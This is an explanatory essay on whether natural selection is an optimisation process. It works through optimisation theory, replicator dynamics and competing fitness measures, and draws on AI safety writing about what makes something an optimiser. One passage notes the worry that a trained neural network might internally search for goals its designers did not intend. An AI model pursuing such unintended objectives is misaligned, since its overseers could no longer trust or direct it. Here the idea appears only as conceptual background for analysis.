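# Natural selection as optimisation: objective functions, search algorithms and the information they use

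## Basic notions: objective, search algorithm and natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and it is still biology's main explanation of why organisms suit the lives they lead. People often describe the process as optimisation. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) gives the evolution of species as an example of optimisation in nature, and *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017), a paper in mathematical biology, describes the maximisation of fitness (success in leaving descendants) as the layman's picture of selection. Some writers go further and compare selection with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by taking many small steps down a slope. How accurate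 these descriptions are depends on the meaning of "optimise", which is narrower in mathematics than "improve".

### Candidates, objectives and peaks

An optimisation problem starts with a set of candidates, such as all the possible designs for a wing, with each design written as a list of numbers like span and thickness. An objective function gives every candidate a score, and the task is to find the candidate with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures something undesirable. Putting a minus sign in front of the score turns one task into the other. Any constraints exclude some candidates regardless of their scores. In engineering a person chooses the objective, and *Engineering Design Optimization* warns that people often choose badly. A designer who minimises the weight of a vehicle may end up with one that costs too much to build.

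For example, the candidates might be points (x, y) on a map of a hill whose height at each point is h = 100 − x² − y². The summit is at (0, 0), where the height is 100. If a constraint requires x to be at least 1, the best permitted point is (1, 0), where the height is 99.

Suppose there is also a taller hill to the east, with its summit at (20, 0) and a height of 150. Both summits are local optima, because no nearby point is higher, but only the taller one is the global optimum, the best point anywhere. Measurements near the lower summit don't reveal the taller one, so a search that looks only at its surroundings can stop there permanently. Some functions don't have this problem. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves that every local minimum of a convex (bowl-shaped) function is also a global minimum. Likewise, every local maximum of a concave (dome-shaped) function is also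 a global maximum.

### One hill, many algorithms

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines an optimisation algorithm as a procedure that computes the next candidate from all past and current information. The hill does not determine which procedure is used. Suppose several searches of the single hill start at (3, 4), where the height is 75.

- Coordinate search, which the textbook chapter *Gradient-Free Optimization* describes, tries the four points one unit away to the north, south, east and west. Their heights are 66, 82, 68 and 80, so it moves south to (3, 3) and repeats. Seven moves bring it to the summit. When no neighbour is higher, it shortens its step.
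- A cruder search steps in a random direction and keeps the new point only if it is higher.
- Gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed) uses the slope. At (3, 4) the height changes by −6 per unit of x and −8 per unit of y. A step of one tenth of that vector leads to (2.4, 3.2), at a height of 84, and each further step covers a fifth of the remaining distance.
- Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature. It lands on the summit in one step, because this hill is exactly quadratic.

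The same algorithm can also search different objectives. Coordinate search doesn't use the formula for h, so it runs unchanged on any surface whose height we can measure. On the landscape with two hills, it climbs from (3, 4) to the lower summit and from (12, 0) to the taller one. Knowing either the algorithm or the objective of a process therefore doesn't tell us the other.

For the same reason, success on one objective is a poor test of an algorithm. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the trivial example of a program that returns the same point whatever the input, and is instantly right whenever that point is the answer. Theorists instead judge an algorithm by its worst performance on a class of functions, and if the class is too broad, every algorithm does badly. Chewi states a theorem for functions of d variables, each between 0 and 1, where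 the searcher may assume only a limit on how steeply the score changes. Suppose the score changes by no more than the largest change in any one variable, and the result must be within 0.05 of the best. Any deterministic algorithm that receives only scores then needs at least 10 to the power d evaluations in the worst case, which is 100 for two variables and ten billion for ten. Variants of the theorem show that using gradients or randomness does not remove the difficulty. Searches that succeed in high dimensions do so partly because the objective has some structure.

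### What a search can receive about a point

Optimisation theorists call the source of a search algorithm's information an oracle, and classify algorithms by the kind of information the oracle returns. Four kinds are relevant to the comparison with evolution.

| Answer | On the single hill | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two points is better | (3, 3) is higher than (2, 4) | comparison |
| A score | the height at (3, 4) is 75 | zeroth-order information |
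| A gradient | at (3, 4) the slopes are −6 along x and −8 along y | first-order information |
| A curvature | each slope falls by 2 per unit moved in its own direction | second-order information |

Coordinate search and the random-step search need only comparisons. Gradient ascent needs the gradient, and Newton's method needs the curvature as well. A rule that gave each candidate copies in proportion to its height would need the scores themselves, since a ranking would not determine how many copies each one gets. An algorithm can also use information that the user doesn't supply directly. *Engineering Design Optimization* points out that a program that receives only scores can estimate slopes from the differences between them.

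Comparisons carry too little information to determine an objective function. In *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) plot three functions that increase with distance from the origin: one convex, one non-convex and one with a sudden jump. Because all three rank every pair of points identically, any search that uses only comparisons will follow the same path on each. Scheinberg and Xiong conclude that optimisation can do without an objective function if there is a consistent ranking of the candidates. So if a natural process responds only to which of two variants does better, there may be no fact, beyond the ranking, about which numerical function it climbs.

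### Natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes in two versions. In the 1978 version, individuals within a species differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). For example, if long-legged wolves catch more prey and raise more cubs, and the cubs inherit long legs, then long legs spread.

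Philosophers have found exceptions to every short formula of this kind. A population can satisfy all three principles and still not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, describes a case in which some parents with a trait have especially many offspring, but these do not especially resemble them, while other parents with the same trait have offspring that do resemble them, but not especially many. The trait is then associated with larger families and is inherited on average, but it need not spread. A population can also change without satisfying all three principles. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) describes two types of cell that both split in two, one faster than the other. The faster type spreads, although no individual leaves more offspring than any other. Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation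 to be random, a condition many people would expect. On this account, selection can act on variation that is already biased towards useful traits, though it then explains less of the result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow, "focused" sense of "selection", which covers only the difference in reproductive success between variants, from a broad, "capacious" sense, which covers Darwin's whole repeating cycle, including inheritance. The distinction matters for any comparison with a search algorithm, because selection in the narrow sense favours some existing variants over others but produces no new ones.

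New variants come from changes to the genotype, an organism's hereditary make-up. Mutation alters the hereditary material, for example through a copying error, and recombination shuffles the material of two parents into new combinations. Reproductive success, however, depends on the phenotype, which is the organism's body, physiology and behaviour. The phenotype develops from the genotype in a particular environment, so a mutation's effect on the phenotype depends on the details of that development.

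### The replicator equation

The simplest mathematical model of selection in the narrow sense follows from an assumption about growth. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, starts with several types of self-copying entity and lets the number of each type i grow at a rate f_i per head. That rate is the type's fitness here, one of several measures that biologists use. Let p_i be the type's frequency, its share of the whole population. The whole population grows at the mean fitness F, the average of the f_i weighted by the frequencies. A share grows at the rate of the part minus the rate of the whole, and so

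dp_i/dt = p_i(f_i − F).

Under the replicator equation, a type spreads while its fitness exceeds the population's current mean fitness and declines once the mean has overtaken it. For species that breed in separate generations, *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) gives a version in which each type's next frequency is its current frequency multiplied by its fitness and divided by the mean fitness.

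For example, a population might start with 90% type A, 9% type B and 1% type C, with constant fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The mean fitness is then 1.11. Initially, A's share falls at a rate of 0.9 × (1 − 1.11) = −0.099 per unit of time, while B's rises at 0.080 and C's at 0.019. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) gives the equation's exact solution for constant fitnesses, in which each frequency at time t is proportional to its starting value times e^(t·f_i). This solution gives the following frequencies over time.

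| Time | A (fitness 1) | B (fitness 2) | C (fitness 3) | Mean fitness F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 2.46 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 2.81 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 2.94 |

B's share peaks at about 32% shortly after time 2. It then declines because the spread of C has raised the mean fitness above B's, which is still 2. The mean climbs towards 3 but cannot exceed it. A type with a fitness of 4 would take over if it were present, but nothing in the equation can create one.

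The replicator equation also leaves out chance, so under it the fittest type always takes over, however rare it is at the start. In a finite population, some individuals leave more descendants than others for reasons unconnected with their type, and the resulting random change in frequencies is called genetic drift. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, explains drift with the Moran model, a population of fixed size in which, at every step, one individual reproduces (fitter individuals more often) and one dies at random. If all types are equally fit, their frequencies wander until only one type remains, and a type that starts as a tenth of the population has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that remains. A single new mutant with an advantage s over everyone else takes over a large population with probability s/(1 + s). If the advantage is 1%, drift therefore eliminates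 about 99 of every 100 such mutants.

Biologists picture this process on a fitness landscape, a term they use for two different surfaces. The first gives a height to each genotype or trait value. In the example, it consists of three points, at heights 1, 2 and 3. The second, which goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, gives each state of the population a height equal to its mean fitness. Here the states are all the possible mixtures of A, B and C, and the highest is pure C. The population in the table climbs this second surface, but not by the steepest route in the ordinary sense. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* also notes this about such paths. From the starting mixture, the steepest route would replace A with C and leave the share of B unchanged, whereas the population at first gains four times as much B as C.

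### Four questions

The terms of optimisation translate easily into those of evolution. Otwinowski and LaMont treat phenotypes as candidate solutions and fitness as the objective function, and designers of algorithms modelled on evolution have long called their objective "fitness". But an engineering problem has an objective because someone specified it, and nobody specified one for living things. The claim that natural selection optimises fitness therefore involves several questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

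1. Is there an objective? In the three-type run there is, because each type keeps its score throughout. Baez lets a type's fitness depend on the numbers of all the types, and a candidate's score can then change as the population does.
2. Is the objective maximised? A population may come to rest on a lower peak, or lose its best type to drift.
3. By what procedure? The replicator equation only sorts the types already present. Mutation and recombination supply new ones, and the search algorithm, if there is one, is whatever these processes amount to together.
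4. With what information? The steps of a population may depend on nothing more than which variants did better, or on how much better they did, or on something equivalent to the slope or even the curvature of fitness.

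## What makes a process an optimiser

A ball that rolls downhill raises a score, if the score is minus its height, yet few people would call the ball an optimiser. Several writers have tried to say which processes deserve the name. Most of them work on AI safety, where the practical worry is that a trained neural network might itself carry out a search for something its designers did not intend. Their criteria disagree about some simple cases:

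- a ball rolling into a valley
- a genetic algorithm, which is a program that scores a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats
- a cattle breeder who lets only the cows with the highest milk yields have calves
- a population under genetic drift alone, in which all types are equally fit
- natural selection.

### A represented objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Producing good results is not enough to meet this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, and the optimiser was the person who designed it.

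The genetic algorithm qualifies as an optimiser because its code contains a scoring function, which the program evaluates for every candidate. The breeder also qualifies, because she compares cows by a standard she has in mind or written down. The ball and the drifting population don't qualify, because they don't search. Natural selection does try out many variants, but nothing in their environment contains a function that scores them, so on a strict reading it isn't an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues nonetheless treat evolution as one. They give its objective, "to a first approximation", as inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes both directly and through the relatives it helps. In a footnote, they say this is only an evocative analogy, which they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny.

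### Convergence despite disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, instead defines optimisation by the behaviour of a whole physical system. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate with 5 while the program is running, the later steps bring it back to 1.414. (Flint allows any number as a starting point, but a negative one would lead to −1.414, the function's other minimum.) Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because after a nudge they come to rest somewhere else. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

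The ball in the valley qualifies as an optimiser, but only weakly. It reaches the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a low fence would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Systems also differ in how easily a tiny change would give them a new target. Editing one line of the scoring function does this for a genetic algorithm, but no change that small would do it for the ball.

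Natural selection meets Flint's definition in the three-type example of the previous section. Any mixture that includes some of type C moves towards pure C, and does so again if someone removes most of the C individuals. In nature the target may move. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (Sotala, 2023) gives the example of England's peppered moths, which were mostly light until soot blackened the cities, then mostly dark, then light again once the air was cleaner.

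Drift also qualifies as an optimiser. The essay *Fruit of Preterition* gives the variance of the random change in a type's frequency p, over one generation in a population of size N, as roughly p(1 − p)/N. In a population of 100 that is half type A, the typical change is about five percentage points. The variance is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so drift continues until one type remains. The populations with a single type therefore form a small target set, and all the mixed populations are in its basin. If a few individuals of the lost type are added, the population drifts back to one of the single-type states. Chance decides which type wins, but Flint allows a target set to have several members.

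This definition is too broad if optimisation is supposed to involve improvement. A review published with Flint's essay points out that the definition is essentially that of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, and that runaway global warming would satisfy it. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, calls such cases "boring optimization", because people usually care about optimisation when it is surprising or impressive.

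### Improbably good outcomes

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) requires an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better and a way of measuring how many there are. We divide the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the total number. The base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal is the "optimization power" in bits. For example, a genetic algorithm might search the strings of 20 binary digits for the one with the most ones. If it finds the string of 20 ones, only that string is at least as good, out of 2²⁰ (about a million), so the optimization power is 20 bits.

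This calculation treats every outcome as equally likely without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a more general baseline, a default probability distribution, which might describe what would happen if nobody acted. For natural selection, drift is a reasonable default. In the three-type example, type C makes up 1% of the population, so it would have a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by drift, but it is certain to take over under the replicator equation. If we rank a population of only C first, selection scores log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A drifting population would occasionally get the same score by luck, so we can't tell from a single outcome which process produced it.

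The choice of baseline matters even more for the ball. If it comes to rest at the lowest of 1,000 positions, it scores about 10 bits when the baseline counts all positions equally, and none when the baseline is how balls normally behave on slopes. Yudkowsky deals with such cases by also requiring that calling something an optimiser let us predict more than a simpler description would. For example, if we already know that a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't help us predict anything more.

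Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argues against definitions that compare an outcome with what would have happened without the system. One of his counterexamples, discussed by Flint, is the human liver. Most people would earn far less without a liver, but the liver isn't optimising its owner's income. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the comparison can also miss real optimisers. If a neighbour would have picked the same cows had the breeder not done so, the breeder makes no difference to the herd but is still choosing cows for their milk. Drift is a useful baseline for measuring the effect of selection, but the size of an effect doesn't show what kind of process caused it.

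### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process tries possibilities, gets feedback on each and tries again. Typically, one trial doesn't change the value of the next, and only the final output matters. In a control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, each action affects which actions are available later, and the process can't return to an earlier state and try again. Demski describes these as clusters of features with no precise boundary between them, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

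A genetic algorithm is a clear case of selection. The breeder is a mixed case, because the farm depends on milk from every generation and can't recover a cow sent to slaughter. Demski calls natural selection "obviously a selection process" but notes that it resembles an online algorithm, one whose performance matters throughout the run. A population has no final output and must survive at every stage. The ball and the drifting population belong in neither cluster, since nothing in them evaluates options or corrects errors.

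| Process | Represented objective | Convergence despite disturbance | Improbably good outcome | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | no | yes, weakly | depends on the baseline | neither |
| Genetic algorithm | yes | usually | yes, by its score | selection |
| Cattle breeder | yes | yes, while the herd still varies | yes, by milk yield | mostly selection |
| Drift alone | no | yes, to a single type | only by luck | neither |
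| Natural selection | no | yes, if fitnesses stay fixed | yes, compared with drift | mostly selection |

Natural selection differs from the breeder in two respects: nothing represents its objective, and its target can move.

### Fowler's argument and the replies

Stephen Fowler, writing for AI safety researchers, uses both differences to argue that evolution is unlike other processes that people call optimisers. The argument starts from Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser.

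1. An optimiser contains an explicit representation of its objective. Someone who trains a neural network can point to the loss function in the code.
2. Nothing in the environment represents fitness in this way.
3. Evolution therefore doesn't fit the definition.

A second argument against calling evolution an optimiser is that the direction in which a population evolves depends on its present make-up, so it can evolve in circles, losing and regaining the same traits. No fixed score could keep rising all the way round such a circle. Fowler adds the weaker point that evolution isn't a separate thing acting on organisms in the way that a designer acts on a bottle cap. Fowler concludes that the claim "evolution is not an optimiser" is largely a dispute about words, and recommends care when comparing evolution to machine learning.

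Flint argues that a system can optimise without having a separate part that does the optimising. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from the loss of a branch, but it can't be divided into an optimiser and a thing being optimised. Flint compares asking which part of the tree is the optimiser with asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

The first argument is valid, and its second premise seems true. The replies concern the definition. A program can repeatedly replace y with y × (1.5 − xy²/2), which is Newton's method for finding one divided by the square root of x. With x = 4 and a start at 0.4, the next values are 0.472, 0.498 and 0.49998, approaching the correct answer of 0.5. We could also pose this problem as minimising the distance between x and 1/y², but that distance appears nowhere in the code. If two programs make identical updates and only one has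 its objective written in the code, it would be odd to say that only that one optimises. Demski makes a related point about plants, which achieve complicated goals without any apparent representation of a target.

Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to represent its objective explicitly, in order to exclude things like bottle caps. A looser requirement would also exclude them: we should be able to work out the objective from the mechanism, without first running the process and then labelling the result. Natural selection meets this requirement in models where each type has a constant fitness. Where fitness depends on what else is in the population, there may be no objective function, in which case selection fails the test for lack of an objective rather than lack of an explicit representation.

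Fowler's second argument is therefore the more serious one, although evolution is not the only process with a moving target. The chess program AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, so its opponent and the best moves change as it learns. Fowler admitted that this example had greatly weakened the original argument, and shifted the criticism to the requirement of explicit representation. One difference from evolution remains, because the rules of chess fix what counts as checkmate and the program contains them. Flint's definition can even include a population that cycles through the same states. If the population returns to the same cycle after a disturbance, all the states in the cycle can belong to the target set, and the population would then be an optimising system without having anything to maximise.

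### The triviality objection

We can describe any process as maximising something by defining a function that equals 1 for whatever the process did and 0 for every other outcome. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even a brick arguably has an objective in this sense, and that knowing it is of no use. *Defining optimization* compares this with the familiar point that any series of decisions is the best one under some set of preferences. If type A happens to take over a drifting population, we can say that drift was maximising the frequency of A.

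We can write such functions down only after seeing the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking sequence. An ordering that ranks this exact sequence first would give the result 30 bits of optimisation, but specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits, so the description saves nothing. Evidence used to infer a target can't also support the claim that the process was optimising for it, so the inferred target has to predict other observations.

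In biology, people risk calculating fitness from the same outcome they want it to explain. Sotala gives the example of a breeder who prefers light moths. One gene with two alleles (versions) affects colour, and the light allele starts at a frequency of 60%. Of 100 moths, the breeder accepts all 36 with two light alleles, 75% of the 48 with one and 50% of the 16 with none, which raises the light allele's frequency to 67.5%. If each accepted moth contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), each original light allele leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one 32.5. The light allele is fitter, but Sotala finds it strange to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured them. Whatever anyone selects is fittest by definition, and the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting.

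Sotala is right about fitnesses that only summarise the last generation. But the acceptance rates of 100%, 75% and 50% also support a forecast. If they stay the same and the moths mate at random, the light allele should reach 74.0% in the following generation. The proportion of moths that the breeder accepts, which is their average fitness in this example, should rise from 80% to 84% and then to 87%. Observation could prove either forecast wrong, so "selection raises average fitness" is a testable claim here.

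It is false as a general law. Sotala gives a counterexample from a textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks and spread by shading their neighbours. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

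## Which quantity fitness is

The programmer of a genetic algorithm writes the fitness function before the run begins. In the earlier search for a string of twenty ones, a string with 17 ones scores 17, whether the program then copies it or discards it by chance. Biologists instead count births and deaths and calculate fitness from them. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same organisms differently.

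The word "fitness" is older than any of these calculations. *The two faces of fitness* (Sober, 2001) explains that it originally meant an organism's vigour, or how well the organism fitted its surroundings. Skill at escaping predators counted towards fitness in this sense, but the peacock's gaudy tail did not seem to. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) divides the modern measures into those a modeller assigns and those the modeller derives from them. The assigned measures describe each type's short-term ability to survive and reproduce, and the derived ones describe a long-term result, such as the probability that the type takes over. The assigned measures correspond roughly to the programmer's objective function, and the derived ones to the outcome of the search.

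### Actual and expected offspring

The simplest measure of fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. By this measure, "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition, and opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained that the theory is a tautology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that biologists have often encouraged the complaint by defining fitness this way.

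In the late 1970s the philosophers Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty replied with the propensity interpretation, which treats fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fit animal may die young, just as a fragile glass may never break. Brandon measured the disposition by the expected number of offspring, the average weighted by probability. Ramsey's *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* gives the example of a wildebeest with a 30% chance of no offspring, 20% of one, 30% of two and 20% of three. Its fitness is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, however many calves it has. Because fitness is no longer defined as the actual number of offspring, a difference in fitness can explain a difference in that number.

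Expected numbers are harder to observe than actual ones. Suppose that earlier counts lead us to expect two types to leave offspring in the ratio 7:3, but in the next generation they leave equal numbers. Either drift caused the difference or the estimate was wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we can't use the earlier counts to decide which, since drift may have distorted them too. We need separate evidence about how the organisms' traits help or hinder them in their environment, such as whether birds overlook dark moths on sooty bark. A complete rule for calculating expected offspring from traits and environment would be the biological counterpart of the programmer's function. Nobody is likely to write one down for a real species, because too many features of the environment matter, but selection could follow such a rule without anyone knowing it.

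### Lifetimes and growth rates

The expected number of offspring over a whole life, which biologists call R0, takes no account of when the births happen. The growth rate r does. In the simplest model, Smith and colleagues let individuals give birth at a rate b and die at a rate d, so that R0 is b/d and r is b − d. We can choose rates for which the two measures disagree:

- A slow type has 0.3 births and 0.1 deaths per head each year. Its R0 is 3 and its r is 0.2.
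- A fast type has 0.6 births and 0.3 deaths. Its R0 is only 2, but its r is 0.3.

After ten years of unchecked growth, a slow individual has on average about 7 living descendants, counting itself, and a fast one about 20. Selection therefore tends to favour the fast type when a disaster has thinned a population and left it room to grow. In a crowded population, selection may favour either type, depending on how crowding acts. *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gives the exact conditions under which evolution maximises r or R0.

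### Bad years and bet-hedging

Both measures need an average when conditions vary from year to year, and using the arithmetic mean can lead to the wrong prediction of which type will win. Desert annuals are the standard example. Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry. A seed that germinates leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a seed that stays dormant has a 90% chance of surviving the year. If half of a plant type's seeds germinate each year, its numbers are multiplied by 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.45 in a wet year and by 0.45 in a dry one. The table compares four germination rates, ignoring crowding.

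| Share germinating | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 1 million seeds after 10 wet and 10 dry years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 4 | × 0 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 80% | × 3.38 | × 0.18 | 1.78 | 0.78 | about 7,000 |
| 50% | × 2.45 | × 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.05 | about 2.7 million |
| 35% | × 1.985 | × 0.585 | 1.285 | 1.08 | about 4.5 million |

The arithmetic mean (add the two factors and halve) ranks the types in the reverse of their order by long-run growth. Growth multiplies from year to year, so the right average for the long run is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two factors. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for holding some seeds back, which reduces growth in good years but limits losses in bad ones.

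Philosophers have concluded more generally from such cases that variation in offspring number lowers fitness. Their usual example compares type A, whose members always have two offspring, with type B, whose members in each generation all have one or all have three, with equal probability. After five good and five bad generations, A has multiplied 1,024-fold and B only 243-fold. Ramsey objects that the comparison is unfair because it holds the arithmetic mean constant even though population growth is multiplicative. A type that alternates between one offspring and four multiplies fourfold every two generations, as A does. If the number of offspring instead varied independently among members of B, the differences would average out within each generation, and a large population of B would double every time, like A. The geometric mean is needed when chance events, such as droughts, affect all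 members of a type together.

Ramsey is right about growth rates, but even the correct long-run growth rate doesn't fully determine which types selection will establish, because variation still matters while a type is rare. Smith and colleagues report that a new mutant with a small advantage s escapes early extinction with probability of roughly 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in offspring number. With an advantage of 1%, that is 2% if the variance is 1 and 0.5% if the variance is 4, for the same expected number of offspring. In their own model of a seed bank, the germination rate that gives a mutant the best chance of taking over is lower than the rate with the highest geometric mean, because the numbers of a more cautious type fluctuate less.

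### Relatives and residents

Inclusive fitness extends the count to relatives. If a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sister raise three extra, it loses 1 and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5, because each of the sister's chicks counts half as much as one of its own. The bird's total leaves out any chicks it raised only because others helped, since those already count towards the helpers' totals. Whether organisms act to maximise this total is a separate question from whether it predicts which genes spread.

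Metz and colleagues regard invasion fitness as the one master concept of fitness. They write it as ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of type X in environment E. The environment includes the other members of the species, so the resident population determines E for a rare mutant. Fitness therefore depends on the environment as well as the type. A tree among bushes has a high invasion fitness, but the same tree has an invasion fitness of zero in a forest of its own type that neither grows nor shrinks.

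Biologists sometimes write that selection maximises R0 and, a few lines later, that R0 must equal 1 because a population can't grow for ever. Both can be true because R0 depends on the environment, E. In the environment that the winning type creates, the winner has an R0 of 1 and every alternative has less.

### Why mean relative fitness cannot rise

Population geneticists mostly work with relative fitness, a type's expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. Suppose the three types of the earlier example breed in separate generations and leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring each. When they make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the population, the average is 1.11, and their relative fitnesses are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.70. The average of these, weighted by frequency, is 1. It is still 1 when the third type has taken over, though that type's relative fitness has fallen from 2.70 to 1. Mean relative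 fitness is always 1 because the mean of W_i/W̄ is W̄/W̄. With growth rates we subtract the mean instead of dividing by it, so the average is always zero.

A statement that selection raises mean fitness must therefore refer to some other quantity. One possibility is fitness measured against a fixed type. With the first type as the standard, the average in the example climbs from 1.11 towards 3. Absolute fitness, the number of surviving offspring, can also rise, but not for long, because in a population of steady size each individual leaves one survivor on average. Lasting improvement has to be measured against a fixed competitor or in a fixed environment. Even in a population on its way to extinction, mean relative fitness stays at 1 until the last member dies.

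### Measure or target

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala extends the point about the moth breeder to natural selection in general. He argues that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not the thing that selection optimises. He is arguing against people who reason about AI from the premise that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness. On his account, evolution favours different traits at different times. In one of his examples, bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote spread among defenceless neighbours. Once all the survivors are immune, bacteria that stop making the toxin save energy and spread, followed by bacteria that also stop making the antidote. The population is then defenceless again, and making the toxin is once more an advantage. Each stage has its own fittest type,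 but Sotala sees no single thing that the whole sequence was optimising.

Leo Gao, replying to the essay, accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines the colour's fitness. In the wild, the favoured colour depends on survival, so pale moths spread when they survive better. The favoured colours are not "drawn from a hat", and Gao concludes that survival and reproduction are closer to what evolution optimises than any colour is.

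Oliver Sourbut defends a similar view by separating fitness before a round of reproduction from fitness after it. Afterwards, we can say only that what propagated did propagate. Beforehand, each variant has a latent fitness, which is a distribution over possible outcomes, and the round is a noisy test of it. Better variants propagate more often than worse ones, so repeated rounds tend to raise latent fitness even though nothing measures it directly. Sourbut adds that we shouldn't expect measured relative fitness to rise, because the standard of comparison shifts as environments, rival species and the population itself change.

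Latent fitness is essentially the propensity interpretation stated in terms of estimation. It answers the charge that fitness merely summarises results, but not the complaint about changing targets. How serious that complaint is depends on why the target changes. For the moths, the cause was soot. On Sotala's illustrative figures, a light moth in a sooty city might leave 3 surviving offspring and a dark one 4, and we can suppose the reverse in clean woods. One function of colour and soot gives all four numbers. When the air cleared, the soot changed but the function didn't, so it is reasonable to say that selection had the same objective in new conditions. The bacteria are a harder case, because their own spread changes which type does best. Sourbut's mathematical argument excludes such cases by assuming a fixed fitness function.

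### What could serve as an objective

A fitness measure can serve as an objective only if each candidate's score stays constant during the search. The measures differ in the conditions this requires.

| Measure | Could it be an objective? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Realised offspring | no | nothing would help, since it is the outcome of a trial and not a property of the candidate |
| Expected lifetime offspring, R0 | yes | an environment that keeps the ranking of types constant, and no advantage to breeding early |
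| Growth rate r | yes | crowding that leaves the ranking by r unchanged |
| Geometric mean | yes | a stable pattern of good and bad years, and numbers large enough to survive the bad ones |
| Inclusive fitness | yes | effects on relatives that add up, and that don't change as the behaviour spreads |
| Invasion fitness | only for a fixed resident | a ranking of types that holds whichever type is resident |
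| Mean relative fitness | no | a fixed type as the standard, which makes it a different measure |

Invasion fitness requires the fewest assumptions about the environment, but it measures only whether one challenger can spread against one resident. These pairwise results define an objective if they form a ranking. They don't for the bacteria, because the toxin-makers can invade the defenceless type, the type with only the antidote can invade the toxin-makers, and the defenceless type can invade the type with only the antidote.

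## Whether natural selection maximises fitness

Even where fitness could serve as an objective, selection might not maximise it. Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings, usually assume that it does, while most population geneticists doubt it. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes an ecology textbook's claim that "individuals should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness" and the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards's view that hill-climbing metaphors are "too crude" for the complexities of inheritance.

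Part of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of "maximise". Birch separates four claims, which differ in whether they are about the population's average fitness or each organism's own, and in whether they are about where evolution stops or which direction it moves in.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness |
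| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the feasible phenotype that maximises its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably moves a population towards such a state |

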